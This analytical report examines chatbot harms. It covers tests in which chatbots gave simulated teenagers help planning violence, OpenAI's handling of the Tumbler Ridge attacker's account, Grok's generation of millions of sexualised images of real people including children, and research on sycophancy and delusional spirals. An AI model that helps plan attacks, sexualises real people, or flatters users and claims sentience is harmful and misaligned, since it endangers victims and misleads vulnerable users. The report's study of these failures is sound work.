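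Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, about a tenth of its responses, which no other product did explicitly. The researchers were talking to a character from a Japanese comic. In one exchange that Gizmodo quotes, the app suggested attacking a company executive. A notice that the content had been filtered appeared only after the user could read the suggestion.

### What the companies replied

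Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced newer models since the test. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers, which tell users the conversations are fictional. This answer is the least relevant to the findings, because a disclaimer doesn't change the content of a reply.

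OpenAI also called the study flawed. The test used a small sample, a broad definition of help, and scripted users who move from a grievance to a practical request within four messages. These weaknesses are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but much weaker reasons to dismiss the overall result, because every product got the same script and scores ranged from 31% to 100%.

Running the same 18 scenarios again would be an easy way to check the claims about fixes and newer models, but CNN and CCDH do not appear to have published a retest. Newer models are not necessarily safer, as KORA's results for successive OpenAI and xAI models showed. CCDH was unsure that Claude would do as well again. NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings* reports that CCDH cited Anthropic's decision to abandon a longstanding safety pledge. That pledge concerned pausing the development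 of dangerous models, so abandoning it is weak evidence about how Claude will reply to teenagers, but the general worry is fair because a good score in December 2025 does not oblige a company to maintain it.

### Does the spread show a business choice?

CCDH argues that Claude's results prove the technology exists, and that other companies lack the will to put safety ahead of speed and profit. The claim about technology seems right for the products at the bottom of the table. If one company could keep its rate of help to 31% in late 2025, an industry-wide technical barrier can't explain rates of 97% and 100%.

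Meta's reply also helps CCDH's case, because if Meta did fix the problem in the few months between the test and the report, it could presumably have done so earlier. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026), a summary of CNN's article, reports that former safety leads similarly said companies know how to block such conversations but are racing their rivals. These former leads are well placed to know this, though some may have left because they disagreed with their employers.

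The argument is weaker as a claim about what companies could achieve if they tried. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said that the requests should have prompted "an immediate and total refusal". No product came close. Claude gave usable help in 22 of 72 responses, and Anthropic presumably did not intend that. The test shows that a company could limit usable help to about 30% of responses, but not how much lower it could have gone.

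The test also doesn't measure how often the chatbots refuse harmless requests. All 720 responses came from conversations about violence, so a chatbot that refused every request would have scored perfectly. Suppose a product refuses 68% of dangerous requests but also turns away one in ten students who want a campus map or are writing an essay about an assassination. Many of those students would move to another chatbot. Without matching harmless conversations, nobody can tell whether Claude recognises danger better than its rivals or is just more cautious. Claude's comment on a "concerning pattern" in one conversation suggests recognition, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

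"Choice" is a fair description of the worst results if it includes neglect. A company may never have decided to help violent teenagers, but it may have decided, in effect, not to spend money on finding out whether it did. Perplexity is mainly a search product, so making its chatbot more cautious could lose it users. That risk adds to the case for a minimum standard that binds every company. The shared test for that standard would have to score needless refusals as well as dangerous help.

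### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A person can still carry out an attack after a chatbot refuses to help. According to the German broadcaster DW, on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. At least 25 other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

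O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the attacker's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required. After the police released the attacker's name, the company found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

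Van Dort (2026) recounts in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. A victim's family alleges in a lawsuit that these employees saw an imminent threat and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders declined. If so, the failure lay more in the company's rule for acting on threats, or in how its leaders applied that rule, than in detection.

It is less clear what part ChatGPT's replies played. Some early press reports, including Desmarais's, said that the attacker used ChatGPT to plan the shooting, but OpenAI had confirmed only that it banned the attacker for violating its policy. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes more serious allegations made later, in a November media report. That report alleged that ChatGPT gave the attacker practical advice about weapons and took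 part in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If that is accurate, Tumbler Ridge involved both the failure that CCDH tested for and a failure to warn.

Security Management cites other such cases: a 16-year-old in Finland who worked on a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot for months before stabbing three classmates in May 2025, and the man behind the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, who had consulted ChatGPT. These cases show that the test's scenarios are realistic, but not that the attacks would have failed without a chatbot.

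### When to tell the police

Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* quotes OpenAI's policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Edelson is a plaintiffs' law firm with an interest in the matter, but the wording is close to O'Leary's. A threshold like this works well for a user who names a victim and a date, but badly for someone who returns to violent fantasies for months without mentioning a plan.

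OpenAI has since loosened the rule. According to O'Leary, reviewers can now refer a case when there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rule. This is only partly reassuring, because the company already knew the outcome when it judged the case. A better check would be to give reviewers a mixture of old cases without telling them what happened next.

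In the letter, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

The new threshold is one company's policy rather than a shared norm, and the company can change it again. O'Leary offered to work with the government and the rest of the industry on best practices for police referrals, which implies that the industry had not yet agreed on any in February 2026. Other developers may have similar rules, but a user's chance of being reported could still depend on which app they used.

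British Columbia and the local school district are suing OpenAI for allegedly failing to warn the police, according to The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police before Tumbler Ridge*. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, The Canadian Press reports in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). It is for the courts to decide whether developers already have a legal duty to warn.

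### The conflict with privacy

Any rule on reporting threats depends on surveillance, because software has to scan everyone's conversations and employees have to read the ones it flags. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and most violent talk comes from novelists, gamers and angry people who will never hurt anyone.

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly flag the wrong people. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 500 million users, and one in a million is planning an attack. Software that catches 90% of those 500 people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 450 attackers and about 500,000 other users. If human reviewers cleared 99% of the false alarms and missed no attackers, the company would still report about 5,000 harmless people to the police, or about 11 for every attacker. A looser threshold would catch more attackers, but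 the police would also visit more harmless people's homes.

Those visits can do harm. Edelson quotes OpenAI's concern that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. The concern is legitimate, though it sounded like an excuse from a company that had failed to report a future killer. An unexpected police visit could be frightening or worse for a teenager in a mental health crisis. Referrals also conflict with the aim of the crisis tests, which is to get people to disclose what is wrong and accept help. Users who expect the chatbot to report them may say less, including some of those most in need of help.

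A common reporting threshold would at least stop companies from competing over how little they report. It would also have to cover detection. OpenAI faces claims about what it knew because it scanned for violent content and had people read the results. A company that never looked would have had nothing to report, so a duty limited to known threats would reward companies for not looking. But a duty to look would require every company in the industry to scan private conversations, and would rule out chatbots whose makers cannot read what users write.

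The trade-off would be easier to judge if every developer published how many accounts it flagged, how many it referred to the police and how many of those referrals the police considered well founded. Legislators could then set a threshold for referrals using error rates instead of one terrible case. O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to working on transparency about its reports to the police.

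## Grok's sexualised images and the child-safety pledges of other developers

In the winter of 2025–26, people on the social network X used the chatbot Grok to produce millions of sexualised images of real people, including children. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. xAI had not joined the eleven companies that promised in 2024 to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The incident is therefore a useful test of what a voluntary pledge can do when a large competitor does not join it.

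### What Grok did and how researchers counted it

X users could ask Grok's account to alter a photo of someone else, and it would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that in late December users began asking it to undress women and children or pose them sexually. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

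There are two estimates of how many were sexual. For the *New York Times*, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that looked for women and another that judged whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It found 12,995 sexualised images (65%), of which 101 probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that makes about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

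The sample contained only 101 cases involving children, so the estimate has a sampling margin of about 20% either way (1.96 × √101 ≈ 20), or a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more, because CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses. Some users were also presumably editing pictures of themselves, as Musk did. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but the data don't support that claim because the figure is a central estimate and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

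Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X, so the group is not a neutral party. But the *Times* used a different method, counted only sexualised images of women and still estimated nearly two million, so the scale is not seriously in doubt. Neither estimate is a failure rate, because neither includes the requests that Grok refused.

### Restrictions on X, but not in the app

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but paying users could still create images that undressed strangers. On 14 January, X said that users, including paying ones, could no longer ask the account for images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

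Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the app could still edit pictures of real people to undress them. Removal of existing images was also slow. Gilmour (2026) reports in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* that 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still public on 15 January.

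This is better evidence of a business choice than the violence test. That test compared different companies, whereas here xAI sharply reduced the problem on one product within about two weeks and left it in place on another. The company could presumably have set the same limits before releasing the feature.

xAI may have had few people to consider the problem. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the product had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. There was also a commercial reason not to act quickly. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

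### The investigations so far

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations by late January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no provisional finding. Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the duties that protect children from harmful content after X fixed an unrelated fault that let unverified accounts see pornography.

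The law also limits what Ofcom can investigate. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that the case concerns X, where the images spread, and not xAI. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers services where users interact, search or find pornography, so many one-to-one chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images, even though it had the weaker restrictions. Britain's privacy regulator has opened a separate inquiry.

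The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services every year. Vergnolle found that X had filed three of these reports without assessing Grok, and had classed the spread of child abuse imagery as a "low risk item" in one of them. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission's investigation was still pending on 3 December 2026. The reporting duty does little to deter a company that can leave its riskiest feature out of its own risk report and wait most of a year for a ruling on whether that was allowed.

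### One company's failure or a general one

The two Grok estimates cover only Grok, so they can't show how often ChatGPT or Gemini would have complied with the same requests. To compare the generators, someone would have to send the same photographs and requests to every major one.

Indirect evidence suggests that the demand and the technology are not unique to Grok, but that the way Grok offered the technology was unusual. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reports that companies in its programme blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content in a year, so people also ask other products for such content. Tools for making sexual deepfakes existed long before Grok. Experts told Conger and colleagues that X differed in how public the images were and how many there were. One of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. By the *Times* estimate,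 Grok posted that many sexualised pictures of women about every five hours, although videos take more work to make than still images.

xAI also ranks near the bottom in broader ratings of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers on "current harms" using nine indicators that are not specific to images. xAI received an F, compared with a B- for Anthropic and a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's grade is little evidence of how well it prevents sexualised images, because Claude had no image output when Anthropic reported on its child-safety work in 2025. Two signatories of the child-safety pledge also scored poorly, with Meta receiving a D- and Mistral an F.

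### What the 2024 commitments require

Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, organised the pledge with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit network for people working on responsible technology. Thorn (2024) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI, which joined in April 2024, and Invoke, which followed in July. They made promises for each stage of a model's life:

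- Training: remove abuse imagery from training data and report it, test models for the ability to produce such images as far as the law allows, and develop ways to identify AI-generated pictures.
- Release: block abusive requests and outputs, give users a way to report problems, and assess models before hosting them, including models from other companies.
- Maintenance: keep abusive models and services that "nudify" children off their platforms and out of search results, fund research, and keep safeguards up to date.

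Even with cleaned data, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may combine the two, so the companies also promised to address the risk of training on both.

The signatories agreed to publish their progress. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) is the first annual report on all eleven, covering April 2024 to April 2025. Google found abuse imagery in data it was preparing for training and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material. Anthropic detected and reported 859 instances in what users submitted. Metaphysic admitted that it had not yet tested its models consistently, and Civitai and Invoke had not checked whether their labels for AI-generated images would survive attempts to remove them.

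Other entries give little detail. OpenAI describes how it cleans its training data in one sentence, with no figures. Mistral reported that it had screened 100% of its datasets, but Portnoff and Simpson point out that it had used a general nudity filter, which can miss abuse imagery. Thorn did not audit any of the answers. Companies could also submit existing transparency reports instead of answering its survey, and Thorn compared promises with practice only for companies that agreed to it. Readers can therefore learn what each company chose to disclose, but not how the eleven companies rank or whether a safeguard works.

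### What the pledge could do about an outsider

xAI does not appear on Thorn's list, so the commitments did not bind it, although it did sign a different pledge, the White House accord. Thorn had no promise to hold xAI to and no progress report to demand from it.

Signing the child-safety commitments might not have changed much at xAI, because they concern children. Of the 12,995 sexualised images in CCDH's sample, 101 probably showed children, which is less than 1%. xAI could have kept every promise and nearly all the images could still have appeared. A careful signatory would probably stop its tool from undressing anyone, since software is bad at judging age from a picture. But protecting adults would be a side effect of the pledge, and the women in the other 99% deserve a rule that covers them directly.

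The pledge also does not offset what a developer outside it may gain. Users who wanted these images could get them on X, and X reported record traffic. Google and OpenAI probably did not want this business, so losing it may not tempt them to drop their safeguards. They would feel more pressure to drop a safeguard that ordinary users dislike, such as a strict filter that blocks harmless photo edits.

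The signatories have some power over outsiders because they run app stores, search engines and cloud services. Their promise to remove nudifying services could in principle be used to cut off a competitor. But the promise describes services that bad actors built to sexualise children, and a general chatbot with tens of millions of users does not clearly fit that description. An agreement by several large companies to exclude a rival would also raise antitrust questions.

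A voluntary standard can matter in court. Vergnolle cites a complaint against xAI alleging that the company failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails". That argument is easier to make when eleven companies have written down what they regard as good practice. Thorn is also trying to turn the commitments into a technical standard through the IEEE, whose working group voted in September 2025 to send a draft to ballot.

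### Bans on nudification tools

A law can bind a company that refuses to sign a voluntary pledge. An EU ban on AI nudification took effect on 2 December 2026 as part of the AI Act (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, as well as child abuse material (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Providers also may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

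That last requirement is the important one for Grok because it applies to the company that supplies the AI system, whether the images end up on a social network or in a private chat. It therefore covers the standalone app that Ofcom could not reach. It also protects adults. However, it might not have stopped all the images made in January, since a picture of someone in a bikini does not necessarily show intimate parts.

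Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. Early signs support her worry about enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported a day after the ban began that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. However, one day is too soon to judge a law, and small anonymous sites are harder for regulators to reach than xAI. The Commission has started with the companies that distribute nudification apps. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reported that the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep these apps off their platforms.

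Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* similarly makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply nudification tools, and requires platforms to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions came into force on 29 June, according to a briefing by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

### When the test is itself a crime

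Testing whether an image generator will depict child abuse is legally riskier than testing how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user, because the test can produce an illegal image. Meta told Portnoff and Simpson that US federal law prohibits creating such material, or attempting to create it, even to test or train child-safety systems. A tester could therefore be at risk even if the model refuses.

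Developers work around this by testing what is legal. Google reports that it wrote more than 19,000 adversarial prompts on child safety and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024, but only "to the extent legally permissible". Meta believes its testing is highly effective. Outsiders have no safe way to check, so an independent group can't publish failure rates for this harm as others have for crisis conversations. A developer that doesn't want to know how often its model fails can also credibly cite the law as a reason not to test.

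The British government has accepted that this is a problem. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images, and proposed a new defence for them. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the result as a delegated power, so a company that starts testing has no protection under the Act until the Secretary of State makes regulations that set the conditions and then authorises that company.

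Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. According to the factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise ordinary AI developers. The section was not yet in force in August 2026. It includes defences for Ofcom, the intelligence agencies and people acting to prevent or investigate crime. Ofcom is therefore better placed than a charity or newspaper to test a suspect product. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom planned to use its own accounts to examine Grok on X in February and March 2026.

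In the United States, Stanford researchers have proposed that Congress create a safe harbor for companies that test whether their models can produce child sexual abuse material, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Two bills address related problems, but neither would protect a developer that tries to make its own model produce an illegal image. The first would give developers civil immunity if they follow a federal framework for screening training data, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), which lists no progress since the bill's introduction in July 2025. The second would protect cloud companies that store abuse material for the police, and it passed from one chamber to the other in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).

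Authorising named testers, as Britain plans to, seems safer than a general exemption, which offenders could try to use as cover. Authorisation would work best as part of a shared norm if ministers authorised outside assessors as well as developers.

None of this should delay a common test for images of adults. Researchers could answer the question the Grok incident left open by asking every major image generator to undress people in photographs, using adult volunteers who agree to have their pictures altered.

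### What hash lists can and cannot catch

The main detection tool that companies already share is the hash list. A hash is a short code that software calculates from an image. Child-protection bodies and the police calculate hashes for abuse images they have found, and a company can compare new files with the list without holding the images. Checking files this way is cheap and fast. The British government's factsheet says that border officers can check a phone against the police database of millions of files in about 15 seconds.

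AI developers can use hash lists to remove known abuse images from training data and to catch users who upload such images to a chatbot. Anthropic and Google both told Portnoff and Simpson that they use or are setting up hash-matching for training data, and Anthropic also uses it for uploads.

Hash-matching can't recognise a picture that nobody has catalogued. The factsheet makes this point about newly made abuse images at the border, and it applies to every image that a model generates. In the Grok case, hash-matching would typically have missed both the innocent photograph that the user started from and the new picture that the chatbot produced. Once investigators have found a generated image and added its hash to the list, other companies can block copies of it, but by then the image has already spread.

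Stopping the first copy of an image requires a classifier, a model that estimates what an image shows, to judge both whether the picture is sexual and whether the person is a child. Metaphysic says its detector for sexual content is around 95% accurate and its age-estimation tools are generally less accurate. Errors are easier to tolerate here than in reports to the police, because a false alarm may only block someone's holiday photo. A rule against sexualising any real person without consent would also make the age estimate less important.

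Labels that identify an image as AI-generated can help the police work out whether it shows a real child who needs rescuing. OpenAI and others attach these labels as metadata, but people can remove them, and Thorn found that almost no open-source releases had adopted labelling.

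## Flattery, a failure that users reward

Most of the people harmed by Grok's pictures had not asked for them, whereas sycophancy mainly puts the user at risk, and the user often enjoys it. This makes a shared norm awkward, because a company that stops its chatbot from flattering people may get lower ratings and lose users to a rival.

### How approval becomes agreement

Developers usually teach a chatbot how to behave through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every reply a score. A larger gap between two scores predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring reply more often. The developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

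If raters choose agreeable replies a little too often, the reward model learns to give higher scores for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how training then magnifies this bias in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The chatbot endorses a user's false belief more often after training exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for replies that endorse the belief than for other replies.

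Even a small bias among raters can make a model much more likely to endorse a false belief. Suppose a model endorses a certain false belief 20% of the time before this training, and raters prefer the endorsement to a correction 60% of the time. In the standard statistical model of such choices, a 60:40 preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4), so training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5 to the power of β. With the same rater bias, gentle training (β = 1) raises the rate from 20% to 27%, and hard training (β = 5) raises it to 65%.

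The effect also depends on how often the model endorsed the belief before training. If it did so in only one of 1,000 replies, the same hard training would raise that to fewer than eight in 1,000. Flattery should therefore grow most where the model was initially unsure, which may help explain why it is so noticeable in personal advice.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the theory on several models and datasets. They often found that agreement received higher rewards, and this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a calculated penalty for agreement from the reward. This would stop training from adding sycophancy, but it would not remove any that the model already had.

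Rival companies can independently end up with flattering assistants by asking people which replies they like. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading assistants and found that human preference data tended to favour replies that match the user's views over accurate ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much larger, later comparison, in which 102 models from 17 companies received 60 standard messages. The messages covered 30 decisions, each presented once by a user leaning one way and once by a user leaning the other. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Because the researchers tested both leanings, the models can't simply have been siding with users who happened to be right.

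The evidence for a shared cause is stronger for flattery than for the other failures in consumer chatbots. The mechanism is known, the bias appears in the preference data, and the fault appears at every company tested, including OpenAI and Anthropic in their joint 2025 test. But the theory does not establish how much of any one product's flattery comes from ratings, and companies can optimize harder for ratings or correct more for flattery than their rivals do.

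### GPT-4o

The best-known case of sycophancy began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts", "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions". The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company had also changed memory and how recent the model's data was. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's early assessment that each change looked beneficial individually but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.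 If so, a company has to test the finished product for flattery, because checking each change separately can miss it.

Some of OpenAI's testers noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", though they had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company went ahead because of good results in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. OpenAI thus treated user approval, which had helped cause the problem, as evidence that there was no problem. Its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

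GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users predated the update, so withdrawing the update did not remove it. In the study described below, Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, months before the update, and it was one of the models that affirmed users much more often than people do.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend or a partner, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. The protesters may have missed the model's warmth or writing style more than its flattery, and they were not necessarily typical users. But the episode shows the pressure a company faces when it takes away a product that people are attached to.

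### Do people prefer the flattering model?

Four sets of experiments bear on this, and their answers depend on what the researchers compared flattery with.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

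The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

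These experiments compared a flattering AI with one that disapproved of what the participant had done. Most people would rather hear that they behaved reasonably than badly, so the result doesn't show that they prefer flattery to balanced advice. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, but report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral version, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. They had 500 people chat briefly with a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, all unlabelled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering AI, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best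 and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

The same researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks and asked those with an AI to discuss personal matters with it every other day. By the end, users of the flattering version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. The difference was small, and they did not spend measurably less time with other people. But three weeks is short, and few of those affected would think to blame a chatbot.

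The flattery in a default model seems to be enough for most users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. One put accuracy first, one was the model's default, and two flattered to different degrees. In one study, 200 people discussed policy with the model, and in another, 198 got feedback on their emails. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the accurate persona was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most flattering 8.7%. Participants found the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate either flattering persona significantly higher than the default. The quality of their finished emails did not differ significantly either. With only about 50 people per persona in each, the studies could have missed modest differences.

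Conlon and Schwardmann studied a larger sample of 1,500 people, who each made ten decisions on matters such as investing, charitable giving and public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The default chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. When the chatbot was instructed to flatter more, this rose to 77%. Participants found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference could be due to chance.

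These results are consistent if approval rises with flattery up to about the level of today's chatbots, then levels off or falls. People prefer the default to an AI that corrects them, but don't want much more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level users like best. That would also explain why the two researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. Competition gives companies little reason to reduce flattery, even though it may have stopped pushing them to increase it.

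The Conlon and Schwardmann study also complicates the claim that sycophantic advice is harmful. Talking to the default chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to push those decisions further apart. The chatbot's information seems to have outweighed its bias. This benefit almost disappeared with the more flattering version. But someone dividing money between investments is in a very different position from someone who believes that a chatbot has become conscious and chosen them, and the evidence on people in that state comes from other sources.

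### Three studies of delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other over time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced psychological harm, according to them or their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' on 78% of a sample.

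More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Chatbots often restated something the user had said, then called the user unique and said the user's thoughts or actions mattered enormously. All but one of the users received messages in which a chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

JCOTS, the Virginia commission, took its figures on replies to suicidal users from these logs. Those figures rest on only 69 messages, which the researchers checked by hand, so the 9.9% of cases in which chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm amounts to about seven. A percentage based on so few cases, from even fewer people, could easily have been half or twice as high. For 82 messages about violence, Moore and colleagues give two rates of encouragement, a third in their summary and 17% in the text of their results.

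A spiral might also serve a company's interest in engagement. In the logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. They continued for over 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. These are correlations. A user who is already devoted to a chatbot will both declare love and keep talking, so the figures don't show that romance caused the longer chats, let alone that a company designed it to. But a company that rewarded long conversations could still encourage these messages without intending to.

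*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) looked at a wider range of cases in less detail. It analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that AI has harmed them or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown, and four mentioned a death by suicide. About a third mentioned an existing psychiatric diagnosis, but only 5.9% mentioned an existing psychotic disorder.

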